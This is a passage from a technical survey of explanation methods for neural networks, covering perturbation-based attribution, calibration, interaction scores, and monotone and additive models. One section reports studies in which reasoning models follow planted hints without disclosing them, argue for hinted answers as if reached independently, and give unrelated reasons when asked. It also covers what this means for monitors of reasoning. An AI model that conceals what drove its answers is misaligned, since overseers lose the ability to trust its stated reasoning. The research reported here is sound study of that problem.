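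I don't think either side is simply wrong, because the two rules serve different purposes. Covert and colleagues concede that conditional sampling can give credit to inputs the model doesn't use. They recommend it for finding hidden influences and suggest other rules for learning how a model calculates. If u is a postcode and w is ethnicity, a lender's model that uses only the postcode still sorts applicants by ethnicity, and only conditional sampling shows this.

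*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which setting one input also changes whatever that input causes in the real world. Suppose u causes w. If the model uses only u, w gets no credit, because setting w doesn't change u. If the model uses only w, u and w each get 0.25, because setting u also changes w. The method can separate direct from indirect effects, but the user has to know which inputs cause which.

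### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues went beyond random removal and built ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a test of attribution methods. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by the attribution under test, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy falls sharply, the attribution has found pixels that matter. They tested 18 attribution methods on three collections of photographs, using 540 altered datasets and five training runs for each.

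Hooker and colleagues showed the effect of retraining on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They deliberately ranked the inputs in the wrong order and removed them in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until the twelve useless inputs were gone.

On photographs, the plain gradient and two refinements of it did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which both combine the gradients from many noisy copies of the image, clearly beat the random ranking. All 18 methods use gradients, so the experiment did not directly test LIME or RISE.

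Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network ROAR retrains is not the one they set out to explain, and *GANMEX* points out that ROAR mostly measures whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. For example, if one takes the model that uses only u, removes u and retrains, the new network learns to use w instead, so accuracy does not fall and u appears unimportant.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the shape of the removed region can also reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object for removal, but the retrained network can still classify the picture from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good attribution scores poorly. The paper's alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias),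 fills the hole with noisy estimates of the missing pixels so that its outline is hard to detect. It needs no retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) identified a further bias that ROAD does not remove. They blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Blurred maps seem to do better because they remove compact regions, which destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. Networks retrained on bird photographs were 71% accurate when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove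 whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Some of the advantage of those two methods may therefore come from the shape of their masks.

### Training with missing parts

If a network is trained on both intact and masked inputs, masked inputs are no longer unlike its training data, and researchers don't need to train a new network for each explanation method. Hase and colleagues add a copy of every training text, with the same label, that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The random choice matters because a mask that depends on neither the content nor the label cannot reveal the label. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) uses masks of this kind to test attributions on photographs.

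Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The choice of removal rule, which had made a large difference before, now made almost none.

One common measure of an explanation's quality is how far the network's confidence falls when the words the explanation selects are removed, with a larger fall counting as better. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best explanations from a random search lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary networks but by only 31.6 in networks trained with missing words. Hase and colleagues attribute the larger fall in ordinary networks to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find a set of words that pushes confidence to an extreme.

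Covert and colleagues proved that an ideal network trained this way gives exactly the output that conditional sampling would give. Given only w = 1, it would output 1, so crediting w is correct, because this network uses w when u is missing. However, the method explains only the new network and not one already in use, so it suits developers who can choose it before training.

### Recalibrating the scores

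A third remedy corrects the network's scores without changing the network itself. A network is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) proves how poor calibration on masked inputs distorts explanations.

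Their theorem concerns the predictive power V(S) of a set of parts, which is how much the average loss falls when those parts are visible instead of everything being masked. The loss for one input is minus the logarithm of the score for the correct class. The theorem divides V(S) into three terms:

V(S) = baseline bias + information − calibration error.

The baseline bias is the distance between the scores for a fully masked input and the true class frequencies. The information term measures how much the scores tell you about the correct class when only S is visible. The calibration error measures how far those scores are from the true probabilities. An explanation should capture only the information term, and V(S) equals that term if the network is calibrated at every level of masking.

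A hypothetical example shows how baseline bias can make a useless part of the input look predictive. Two classes are equally common, but the network gives the first a score of 0.9 when everything is masked, so its average loss is 1.20. Revealing a part that carries no information but happens to bring the score to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69. That part therefore has a predictive power of 0.51, all of it due to baseline bias.

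A second theorem bounds the error in a single explanation, but the bound is too loose to be very useful. At 95% confidence, the bound on the mean squared error of Shapley values is above 4.8 even for a network with no calibration error, although the error cannot exceed 4 when scores are between 0 and 1.

The correction, ReCalX, extends temperature scaling, a standard method that divides the network's raw scores by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident. ReCalX sorts masks into ten levels by the share of the input they remove, and fits a separate temperature for each level on 200 images with ten random masks each. When an explanation method submits a masked image, ReCalX applies the temperature for its mask's level. This doesn't change the order of the classes, so the network's predicted class stays the same.

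The table gives the highest calibration error that each of four image classifiers reached at any level of masking. The first three columns of numbers are for pixels set to zero.

| Network | Uncorrected | One temperature | One for each level | Uncorrected, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 | 0.416 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 | 0.037 |
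| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 | 0.055 |

A single temperature fitted to intact images made ViT worse. The last column also matters for choosing a removal rule, because blurring caused much smaller errors than zeros in three of the four networks, even though blurring has no justification in probability theory.

Better calibration also improved explanations, at least on tabular data. Decker and colleagues ranked the inputs of an electricity dataset by Shapley value, removed the top three and retrained. The loss rose by 33% with recalibrated scores and by 24% with the original ones. This test avoids the problem of telltale masks because it removes the same columns from every record. An earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), found that recalibrated explanations of image classifiers also agreed better with the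 regions people look at. This is weaker evidence because a network may well rely on something people ignore.

Recalibration can correct a network's confidence but not its misclassification of a masked image. If a network classifies a grey patch as a road, "road" remains its top prediction and only the score changes.

### Separating lasting effects from passing ones

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) tries to count strange reactions separately instead of preventing them. It takes two images that differ in one respect, such as the background, and reveals both step by step from the same blank state, recording the difference between their scores at each step. If the complete images get clearly different scores, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction as contradiction. If the complete images get nearly the same score, all the earlier differences count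 as fragility.

In an audit of 72 image classifiers, changing only the way the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%. The evidence barely changed, while fragility grew more than fourfold. An explanation based only on the size of the response would have counted nearly all of that increase as importance. However, fragility can also arise when an image lies close to the boundary between two classes, so it doesn't purely measure how unusual an input is.

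## Perturbing the text given to language models

A researcher can remove words, sentences or, when a language model answers from retrieved material, whole passages. This usually means deleting the text or replacing it with a placeholder. What to measure is less obvious. A model that labels film reviews as positive or negative has a class score, as an image classifier does, but a model that writes its answers has no single score to record.

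The usual substitute is the probability of the original answer. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers run the model on the complete prompt and keep its answer. For each masked prompt, they then multiply the probabilities of that answer's tokens to get the probability that the model would write the same answer. In practice, they average the logarithms of the token probabilities. The result can serve as v(S), the score when only the parts in S remain, so LIME and Shapley values work on text as they do on images.

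Text also makes one removal rule more practical. Averaging over everything a missing part could be, given the rest, is hard for photographs, but a language model already assigns probabilities to texts. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the model under study to fill its own gaps. Their score for a token is

log [ Pr(answer | prompt) / Pr(answer | prompt with that token unknown) ],

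where the lower probability is an average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how well each fits the words on both sides. No second network is involved, but the calculation requires the model's full list of token probabilities. It also scores one token at a time, so it can miss a token whose information appears elsewhere in the prompt.

### Scores for combinations of words

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the praise depends on "never" and "fails" together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that methods that score each word separately miss the combination and mark both words as positive. Earlier methods for scoring combinations listed every one up to a given size, and a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Those methods stopped being practical at around 20 parts, while SPEX, short for Spectral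 Explainer, handles about 1,000.

It does so by rewriting the model's output as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each set T of parts:

F(T) = (1/2ᵈ) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S),

where d is the number of parts and the sum runs over all masks S. In words, F(T) is half the difference between two averages, the average score over masks that keep an even number of the parts in T and the average over masks that keep an odd number.

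For the toy models P = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6bc and Q = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6max(b, c), the pair coefficient for b and c needs only four scores. The input a cancels out, so we can set it to 0:

P: (0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.7) / 4 = +0.15

Q: (0.1 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.7) / 4 = −0.15

The complete lists of nonzero coefficients are short.

| Set T | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set (the average score) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| a | −0.10 | −0.10 |
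| b | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| c | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| b and c | +0.15 | −0.15 |

The single coefficients are negative only because a part counts as odd when it is present. They are the same in both models, as the Shapley values were, but the pair coefficient differs. It is positive in P because b and c have more effect together than their separate effects combined, and negative in Q because either can replace the other.

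The coefficients also correctly predict the scores when a smudge hides c. Removing c reverses the sign of every term that contains it. In P, this lowers the c term and the pair term by 0.3 each, so the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3. In Q, the c term falls by 0.3 but the pair term rises by 0.3, so the score stays at 0.9. Shapley values predicted 0.6 for both.

### How SPEX finds the coefficients that matter

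A text with 1,000 parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, far too many to calculate. SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero, a property called sparsity, and on most of the large ones involving fewer than five parts.

The search starts by using eight on/off switches to control all the parts. For each part, a random combination of the switches determines whether it is kept or removed, so the 256 possible settings produce 256 masks. The Fourier transform of the scores for these masks has only 256 values, each the sum of a huge number of the original coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient.

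SPEX then identifies which set of parts that coefficient belongs to. It repeats the runs with certain parts flipped, so that kept parts are removed and removed parts are restored. A flip reverses the sign of F(T) if it affects an odd number of the parts in T, so a series of flips gives each set its own pattern of signs. SPEX chooses the flips using an error-correcting code, so it can identify the set even if some measurements are slightly off. The coefficients it has identified help it separate the remaining sums. The whole procedure uses three random wirings of the switches.

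Kang and colleagues measured how well the recovered formula predicts the model's output on 10,000 new random masks for each text. They used R², the share of the variation in output that the formula accounts for. On P or Q, the best possible list of separate scores reaches an R² of 0.71, and adding the pair term brings it to 1. On long texts, SPEX beat methods with separate scores by up to 20%. In a question-answering task that required combining several Wikipedia articles, the interactions it found also matched the sentences that people had marked as necessary. The models in these comparisons were small, with at most about three billion weights.

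### Decision trees as a stand-in

The drawback of SPEX is that it needs many model runs. With 100 parts, it takes about 20,000 runs to explain one output, according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*. They reduced the number of runs by using a second regularity, hierarchy. When a set of parts has a large coefficient, the smaller sets made by dropping one member usually have large coefficients too. P and Q both fit this pattern, because the pair of b and c appears alongside b and c individually. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of these smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

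Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, since a tree splits on one input and then on a second within each branch. ProxySPEX therefore works in three steps:

1. Draw random masks and run the language model on each masked text.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the model's output from the mask. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors that the earlier ones left.
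3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests.

The third step needs no further runs of the language model, because it uses the trees in its place. ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and it was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model fitted with the lasso. The linear model stopped improving as masks were added, as expected if the remaining variation comes from interactions. With few runs, SPEX often did worse than the linear model, so its advantage depends on using many runs.

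These faithfulness figures come from random masks, which almost always keep between 40% and 60% of the words in a 300-word review. A high R² therefore shows only that the formula predicts how the model responds to text with about half its words missing, which is off-distribution for most models. Butler and colleagues also mention that SHAP had an R² below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average. The choice of masks probably explains part of this result, because Shapley values give most weight to nearly full and nearly empty masks, which random sampling hardly ever draws.

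### Explaining a closed model through an open one

All of this requires probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models may not provide. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family provide none. An auditor might hope to explain a closed model by studying an open one that gives similar answers. Chlenski and colleagues tested this idea on eleven models. The closed ones they used, such as GPT-4o, provided some probabilities.

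Researchers gave language models yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time and recorded how far the balance between "yes" and "no" shifted. They calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit to another's results explains. The median r² between open and closed models was 0.67 for the answers but only 0.40 for the effects of removing sentences, so two models can agree on an answer while depending on different sentences.

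The gap between these figures overstates the contrast, because much of the agreement on answers comes from both models being right. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the r² for answers was 0.66 overall but fell to 0.42 and 0.35 among questions with the same correct answer. Even so, 0.40 is low for anyone who wants to use one model's explanation for another. Attention patterns, which show how much a model draws on each part of the text internally, were a worse guide. They were very similar across the open models but predicted almost none of the variation in the effect of removing a sentence.

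Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, estimate which prompt sentences influenced a given part of a response when the interface returns only text. To do this, they train a separate network to recognise which prompts and responses belong together. They describe the result as observational, not causal. A sentence that merely resembles the response could score highly without having affected it.

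### Passages the model does not need

Many systems give a language model retrieved documents and ask it to answer from them. Context attribution scores how much each passage contributes to the answer, usually by removing passages. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) shows that these scores become ambiguous when the model already knows what a passage says. Suppose a passage states that a command works in version 1 of a software library, and the model learned the same fact in training. Removing the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage scores near zero, as an irrelevant one would.

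In this case the model behaves like Q, with the passage as b and the model's training as c. Either is enough to produce the answer, but the experimenter can remove only the passage. The low score correctly reflects that the answer would have been the same without the passage, but it is wrong as a measure of whether the passage supports the answer, which is what a person checking sources wants to know.

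Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods by comparing a model's rankings of passages before and after further training on the relevant material. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, agreement for LLaMA 3 8B was between 0.36 and 0.43. They also adapted the methods to identify whether a fact came from the prompt or from training, but the scores could not do this reliably.

### Scores for features inside the model

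Researchers have also applied SHAP to features inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP scores for such features predict the effect of changing them. They trained small classifiers to recognise positive and negative film reviews from the features of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and calculated SHAP scores for these classifiers. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

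The rank correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its effect was only 0.26 with a linear classifier and 0.28 with a small neural network, and the scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. Part of the mismatch may arise because SHAP explained the classifiers, which need not use the features as GPT-2 does. With the small network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right. The scores identified the affected features well above chance when Xie and Al-Moubayed appended an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, but did little better than guessing when they deleted a sentence's only emotional word.

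### Inserting hints to test stated reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Probing these models is still useful because the written reasoning is also an output and may leave out what determined the answer. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint in the prompt that points to a particular option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

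In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The hint changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. Young cites lower rates from Chen and colleagues, who found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

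This does not establish that models have become more open. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, and suggests that the difference could come from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model or a different standard for what counts as acknowledgment. The choice of standard has a large effect. Young had two systems judge the same reasoning. One was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models.

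| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

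Rates also differ between the reasoning text and the final answer. A keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the answer usually wouldn't learn about the hint. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, still report low rates for two small models, 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B.

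A model's answer sometimes changes by chance, so comparing one run with the hint to one run without it cannot show whether the hint caused the change. Newer tests therefore repeat each question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses ten runs with the hint and ten without, and *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) uses 200 to 500 runs per condition.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared plain hints with hints that a model has to decode, for instance by solving an arithmetic problem. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All eleven followed plain hints more often than chance, frequently without mentioning them. When the hints were coded, the rate at which most models followed them without mentioning them fell close to chance. One explanation is that the decoding is too hard to do without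 writing it down, which would be good news for people who monitor reasoning for dangerous plans. But the experiment does not rule out that models are less inclined to follow a hint once they have spelled it out.

Dhoot and colleagues also measured how often a model follows a hint separately from how often it fails to mention a hint it followed. Gemini 3 Flash followed plain hints most often but was average at disclosing them, whereas GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often and disclosed them least. A single combined rate would hide this difference, and the non-disclosure rate matters more for a monitor.

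In everyday use, a model may be influenced by an email or web page it opens rather than by the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, with identical wording in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. When the answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to state that decision in its reasoning if the signs came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Tests that put the hint in the question may therefore overstate how often models that work with tools disclose such influences.

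### What an unmentioned hint shows

If a hint reliably changes a model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, someone reading the reasoning would miss an important influence on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many researchers conclude too much from such omissions. Reasoning text compresses a large calculation into a few sentences, so it can be incomplete without being false, and it may still have helped produce the answer.

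To check the last point, they split the hint's effect in two. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer.

Direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(question, original reasoning)

Indirect effect = p(question, reasoning written with hint) − p(question, original reasoning)

The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint from the question but keeping the reasoning written with the hint present. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint had therefore changed the answers by changing the reasoning, even though none of the reasoning mentioned the professor.

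*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that in reasoning that never mentioned a piece of misleading evidence, the probability of the wrong answer typically reached one half about a third of the way through, so the answer was not already fixed when the model began to write.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each answer many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 reasoning texts mentioned the professor hint came close to 90%, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. For hints in metadata, the chance hardly rose with more samples. Users normally see only one of those texts, so this offers little reassurance in practice.

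Their argument shows that such reasoning can contribute to an answer, but it can still mislead its reader. Dhoot and colleagues found this when testing OLMo-3, an open model, at successive stages of training. At one stage, the model's reasoning often disclosed that it had followed the hint. After further training on preferences, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to argue for the hinted answer as if it had reached that answer independently. Altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes is also an unreliable way to detect such cases. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) cites a test with known answers in which measures of this kind did worse than chance.

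Asking a model afterwards does not reliably reveal what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences directly into the reasoning of three models. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the models named Einstein almost every time, unless the inserted text told them to avoid him. Across 50 such questions, the insertions made the expected item appear 56 to 93 percentage points less often. When asked why it was missing, the models usually gave an unrelated reason. When the inserted text gave hatred of humans as the motive for the omission, they acknowledged it in 1% to 18% of cases.

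Luo and colleagues delete text to prevent hidden influences on a model's answer instead of exposing them. In an example they take from earlier work, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job and preferred the woman even when their genders were swapped, but its explanations never gave gender as a reason. In their method, a second model lists the facts in the question and deletes those that the explanation doesn't credit. The first model then answers the shortened question without seeing the original. On questions with hints, the correlation between how much each part of the question affected Qwen3.5-9B's answer and how often the explanation credited that part rose from 0.27 to 0.87. Telling the model to ignore the user's opinion raised the correlation only to 0.48. The method depends on the second model finding every relevant fact. It also produces a new answer that fits its explanation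 better, without revealing why the model gave the first one.

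## Training networks with monotone or additive constraints

A credit score should not fall when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. A network trained on past loans can break this rule, for instance because a few high earners in the data defaulted. Perturbing individual applicants' incomes reveals violations only in the cases tested. A designer who controls training can prevent violations for every possible applicant by making the score monotone in income, which means it never falls as income rises.

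One reason to require monotonicity is fairness. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that it would be unfair for a university to pick one student over another who has a higher test score and is otherwise identical. Requiring monotonicity can also improve accuracy, because if the true relationship is monotone, the constraint prevents the model from learning noise that contradicts it.

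### Storing values at the corners of a grid

Checking whether a complicated function is monotone can be very hard. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, made it easy with a lattice model, which works in three steps:

1. Calibrate each input. A curve made of straight segments rescales it to a number between 0 and 1. A category, such as a country, gets a number of its own.
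2. Look up the corners. The model stores one value for every combination of lowest and highest inputs. With two inputs, these are the four corners of a square.
3. Interpolate. Between corners, the output is an average of the stored values, with more weight on nearer corners.

Training sets the curves and the corner values together. For two calibrated inputs x and y, the formula is

f(x, y) = θ₀₀(1 − x)(1 − y) + θ₁₀x(1 − y) + θ₀₁(1 − x)y + θ₁₁xy,

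where θ₁₀ is the value stored for x = 1 and y = 0, and so on. The slope of f in the x direction is

(1 − y)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + y(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁),

which is a weighted average of two differences between neighbouring corners. If neither difference is negative, f cannot fall anywhere as x rises. If one is negative, f falls along that edge of the square. The guarantee therefore amounts to two inequalities for each input, and the training program keeps the corner values within them at every step.

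The corners also make the toy models easy to read. Leaving out the part of the score that doesn't depend on b or c, a lattice stores these values:

| Corner | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Neither b nor c | 0 | 0 |
| b only | 0 | 0.6 |
| c only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Anyone can see that P needs both inputs and Q needs only one, without running a single perturbation.

Gupta and colleagues trained lattices to decide whether two business listings describe the same business. They used 8,000 training pairs and nine inputs, and required the score to rise with seven of the inputs, such as the similarity of the street names. The constrained lattice was 81.9% accurate, compared with 81.4% for the lattice without constraints and 81.2% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. But they tuned the lattice with the constraints in place and then removed them without retuning, which favours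 the constrained version.

Calibration keeps the grid small. In another task, matching advertisements to search queries, the calibrated model had 57 parameters, while the best grid without calibration had 1,024 and was no more accurate.

### Many small lattices instead of one large one

The number of corners in a lattice doubles with each input. One of Gupta and colleagues' models had 16 inputs and so 65,536 corners. Adult, a public dataset for predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, has 90 inputs in its usual coding, so a single lattice for it would need more than 10²⁷ corners.

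*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) replaces the single lattice with layers of small ones. The network for the Adult dataset has 70 lattices with five inputs each, or 2,240 corners in total. A linear layer before the lattices forms weighted sums of the original inputs, so the network can learn which inputs to combine. Its weights on monotone inputs cannot be negative. If a lattice receives a monotone input, the next layer treats that lattice's output as monotone too, which preserves the guarantee through to the final score. The linear and calibration layers are necessary because, with this kind of interpolation, lattices that feed directly into one another are equivalent to one large lattice.

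The table compares the test results with those of an earlier ensemble of small lattices and those of a min-max network, an older monotone design that takes minimums and maximums of linear functions.

| Task | Deep lattice network | Earlier lattice ensemble | Min-max network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 86.08% | 85.87% | 84.63% |
| What a user intends | 72.48% | 72.01% | 72.02% |
| Whether a result is useful | 65.26% | 65.13% | 63.65% |
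| Rating by human judges (squared error) | 1.2096 | 1.2109 | 1.3447 |

The gains over the earlier ensemble are small, and on Adult the deep network needed 12 times as many parameters. Every model in the comparison is monotone, so the results don't measure the constraint's effect on performance. Depth also makes the model much harder to read, since a corner now stores the response to a mixture of inputs instead of to a named combination such as "b without c".

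Lattices are still in use. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) uses them to forecast cumulative distribution functions, which by definition cannot decrease.

### Guarantees for more ordinary networks

Because lattices are computationally demanding and rigid, *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) proposes leaving the network's design unchanged and adding a penalty during training whenever the score moves in the wrong direction. This discourages violations but does not rule them out.

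Liu and colleagues added the missing proof that the trained network is monotone. They penalise negative slopes at random points during training, then search for the lowest slope over all permitted inputs. In a network whose units output max(0, sum), the slope depends only on which units are active, so they search over patterns of active units. If the lowest slope is negative, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. Checking a layer of 100 units took under four seconds, but the computation grows so fast that they have to check deeper networks two layers at a time.

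One of their examples shows that perturbing inputs one at a time can miss violations of monotonicity. They trained a network with a penalty on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 people arrested in Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. For one person's record, the risk score behaved correctly when they varied each of four inputs, such as the number of prior convictions, on its own. Yet a record with lower values on several of these inputs at once got a higher risk score.

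An older approach is to forbid negative weights. With the rule max(0, sum), this also excludes some monotone functions. The slope of max(0, sum) never decreases as the sum grows, so b can never matter less when c is present than when c is absent. Such a network can express P but not Q, although both are monotone. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that alternating the rule with its mirror image, min(0, sum), removes this limitation. Four layers are then enough to match any monotone function at any finite number of points. Keeping max(0, sum) but using only negative weights has the same effect, because the negative signs in two successive layers cancel. The one-unit network for Q at the start of this report works this way for b and c.

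Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, limit the slopes instead. They restrict the weights of a network g so that its slope in each input lies between −λ and λ, a so-called Lipschitz constraint, and then add λ times each monotone input:

f = g + λ × (sum of the monotone inputs).

The slopes of f with respect to those inputs now lie between 0 and 2λ. On COMPAS, a network of this kind with 37 parameters was 69.3% accurate, compared with 68.8% for Liu and colleagues' network, which had 23,112 parameters.

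Sartor and colleagues put the designs side by side:

| Design | Source of the guarantee | COMPAS | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | Inequalities between corners | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Certified network | Proof after training | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Non-negative weights, S-shaped units | Signs of the weights | 69.3% | 65.2% |
| Lipschitz network | Limited slopes plus a linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% |
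| Sartor and colleagues' network | Signs of the weights matched to the rule | 69.5% | 65.4% |

These differences are too small to support strong conclusions. Liu and colleagues had measured only 67.3% on COMPAS for a network with non-negative weights, so the details of one baseline can affect the results more than the choice between most of these designs.

Work in 2026 has mostly combined guaranteed monotonicity with other properties. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, use networks with a learned curve on every connection, which a person can plot. Their version matched other monotone networks on some datasets and trailed on others. They also proved that when a network turns inputs into smooth features that group similar examples together, a monotone network can preserve the same groups with at most twice as many features. This is because any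 smooth feature is the sum of a rising part and a falling part, and the two can be kept as separate features, with the falling one reversed so that both rise. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proposes another monotone design, for certifying safety.

### What a guarantee leaves unknown

P and Q are both monotone in all three inputs, but knowing this isn't enough to predict what happens when a smudge hides one of two signs of a disease. Monotonicity fixes the direction of an input's effect, but not its size or how it depends on other inputs. It also places no limits on the effects of unconstrained inputs, which make up 23 of the 28 inputs in the loan data.

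The guarantee also holds only when all other inputs stay the same, which is rare in practice. The loan models must not predict a higher risk of default when income or length of employment goes up. But a person who moves to a better-paid job has a higher income and less time with their employer, so the predicted risk can rise without breaking either rule.

A guaranteed property need not be desirable. Following earlier work, You et al. made one of their four constraints on the Adult dataset reflect the gender wage gap. This presumably means that the model can never predict a lower chance of high income for a man than for an otherwise identical woman. Such a constraint may describe wages accurately, but it would be indefensible in a lending model.

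### Additive models

An additive model gives up joint effects altogether in exchange for a complete description. Its score is a constant plus one function for each input:

f(x) = k + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Statisticians have long used additive models, which sum a smooth function of each input. In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues made each function a small neural network that sees only one input, and trained all the networks together. Plotting each network's output against its input gives one curve per input. Together the curves are the whole model, so they show exactly what it does, without any sampling of masks.

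The toy models show the price. The best additive fits over all eight combinations of inputs, measured by squared error, are

P ≈ −0.05 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.3c

Q ≈ 0.25 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.3c.

The slopes for b and c are 0.3 in both. Only the constants differ. With a absent, the fits give these scores:

| Inputs present | P | Fit to P | Q | Fit to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither b nor c | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
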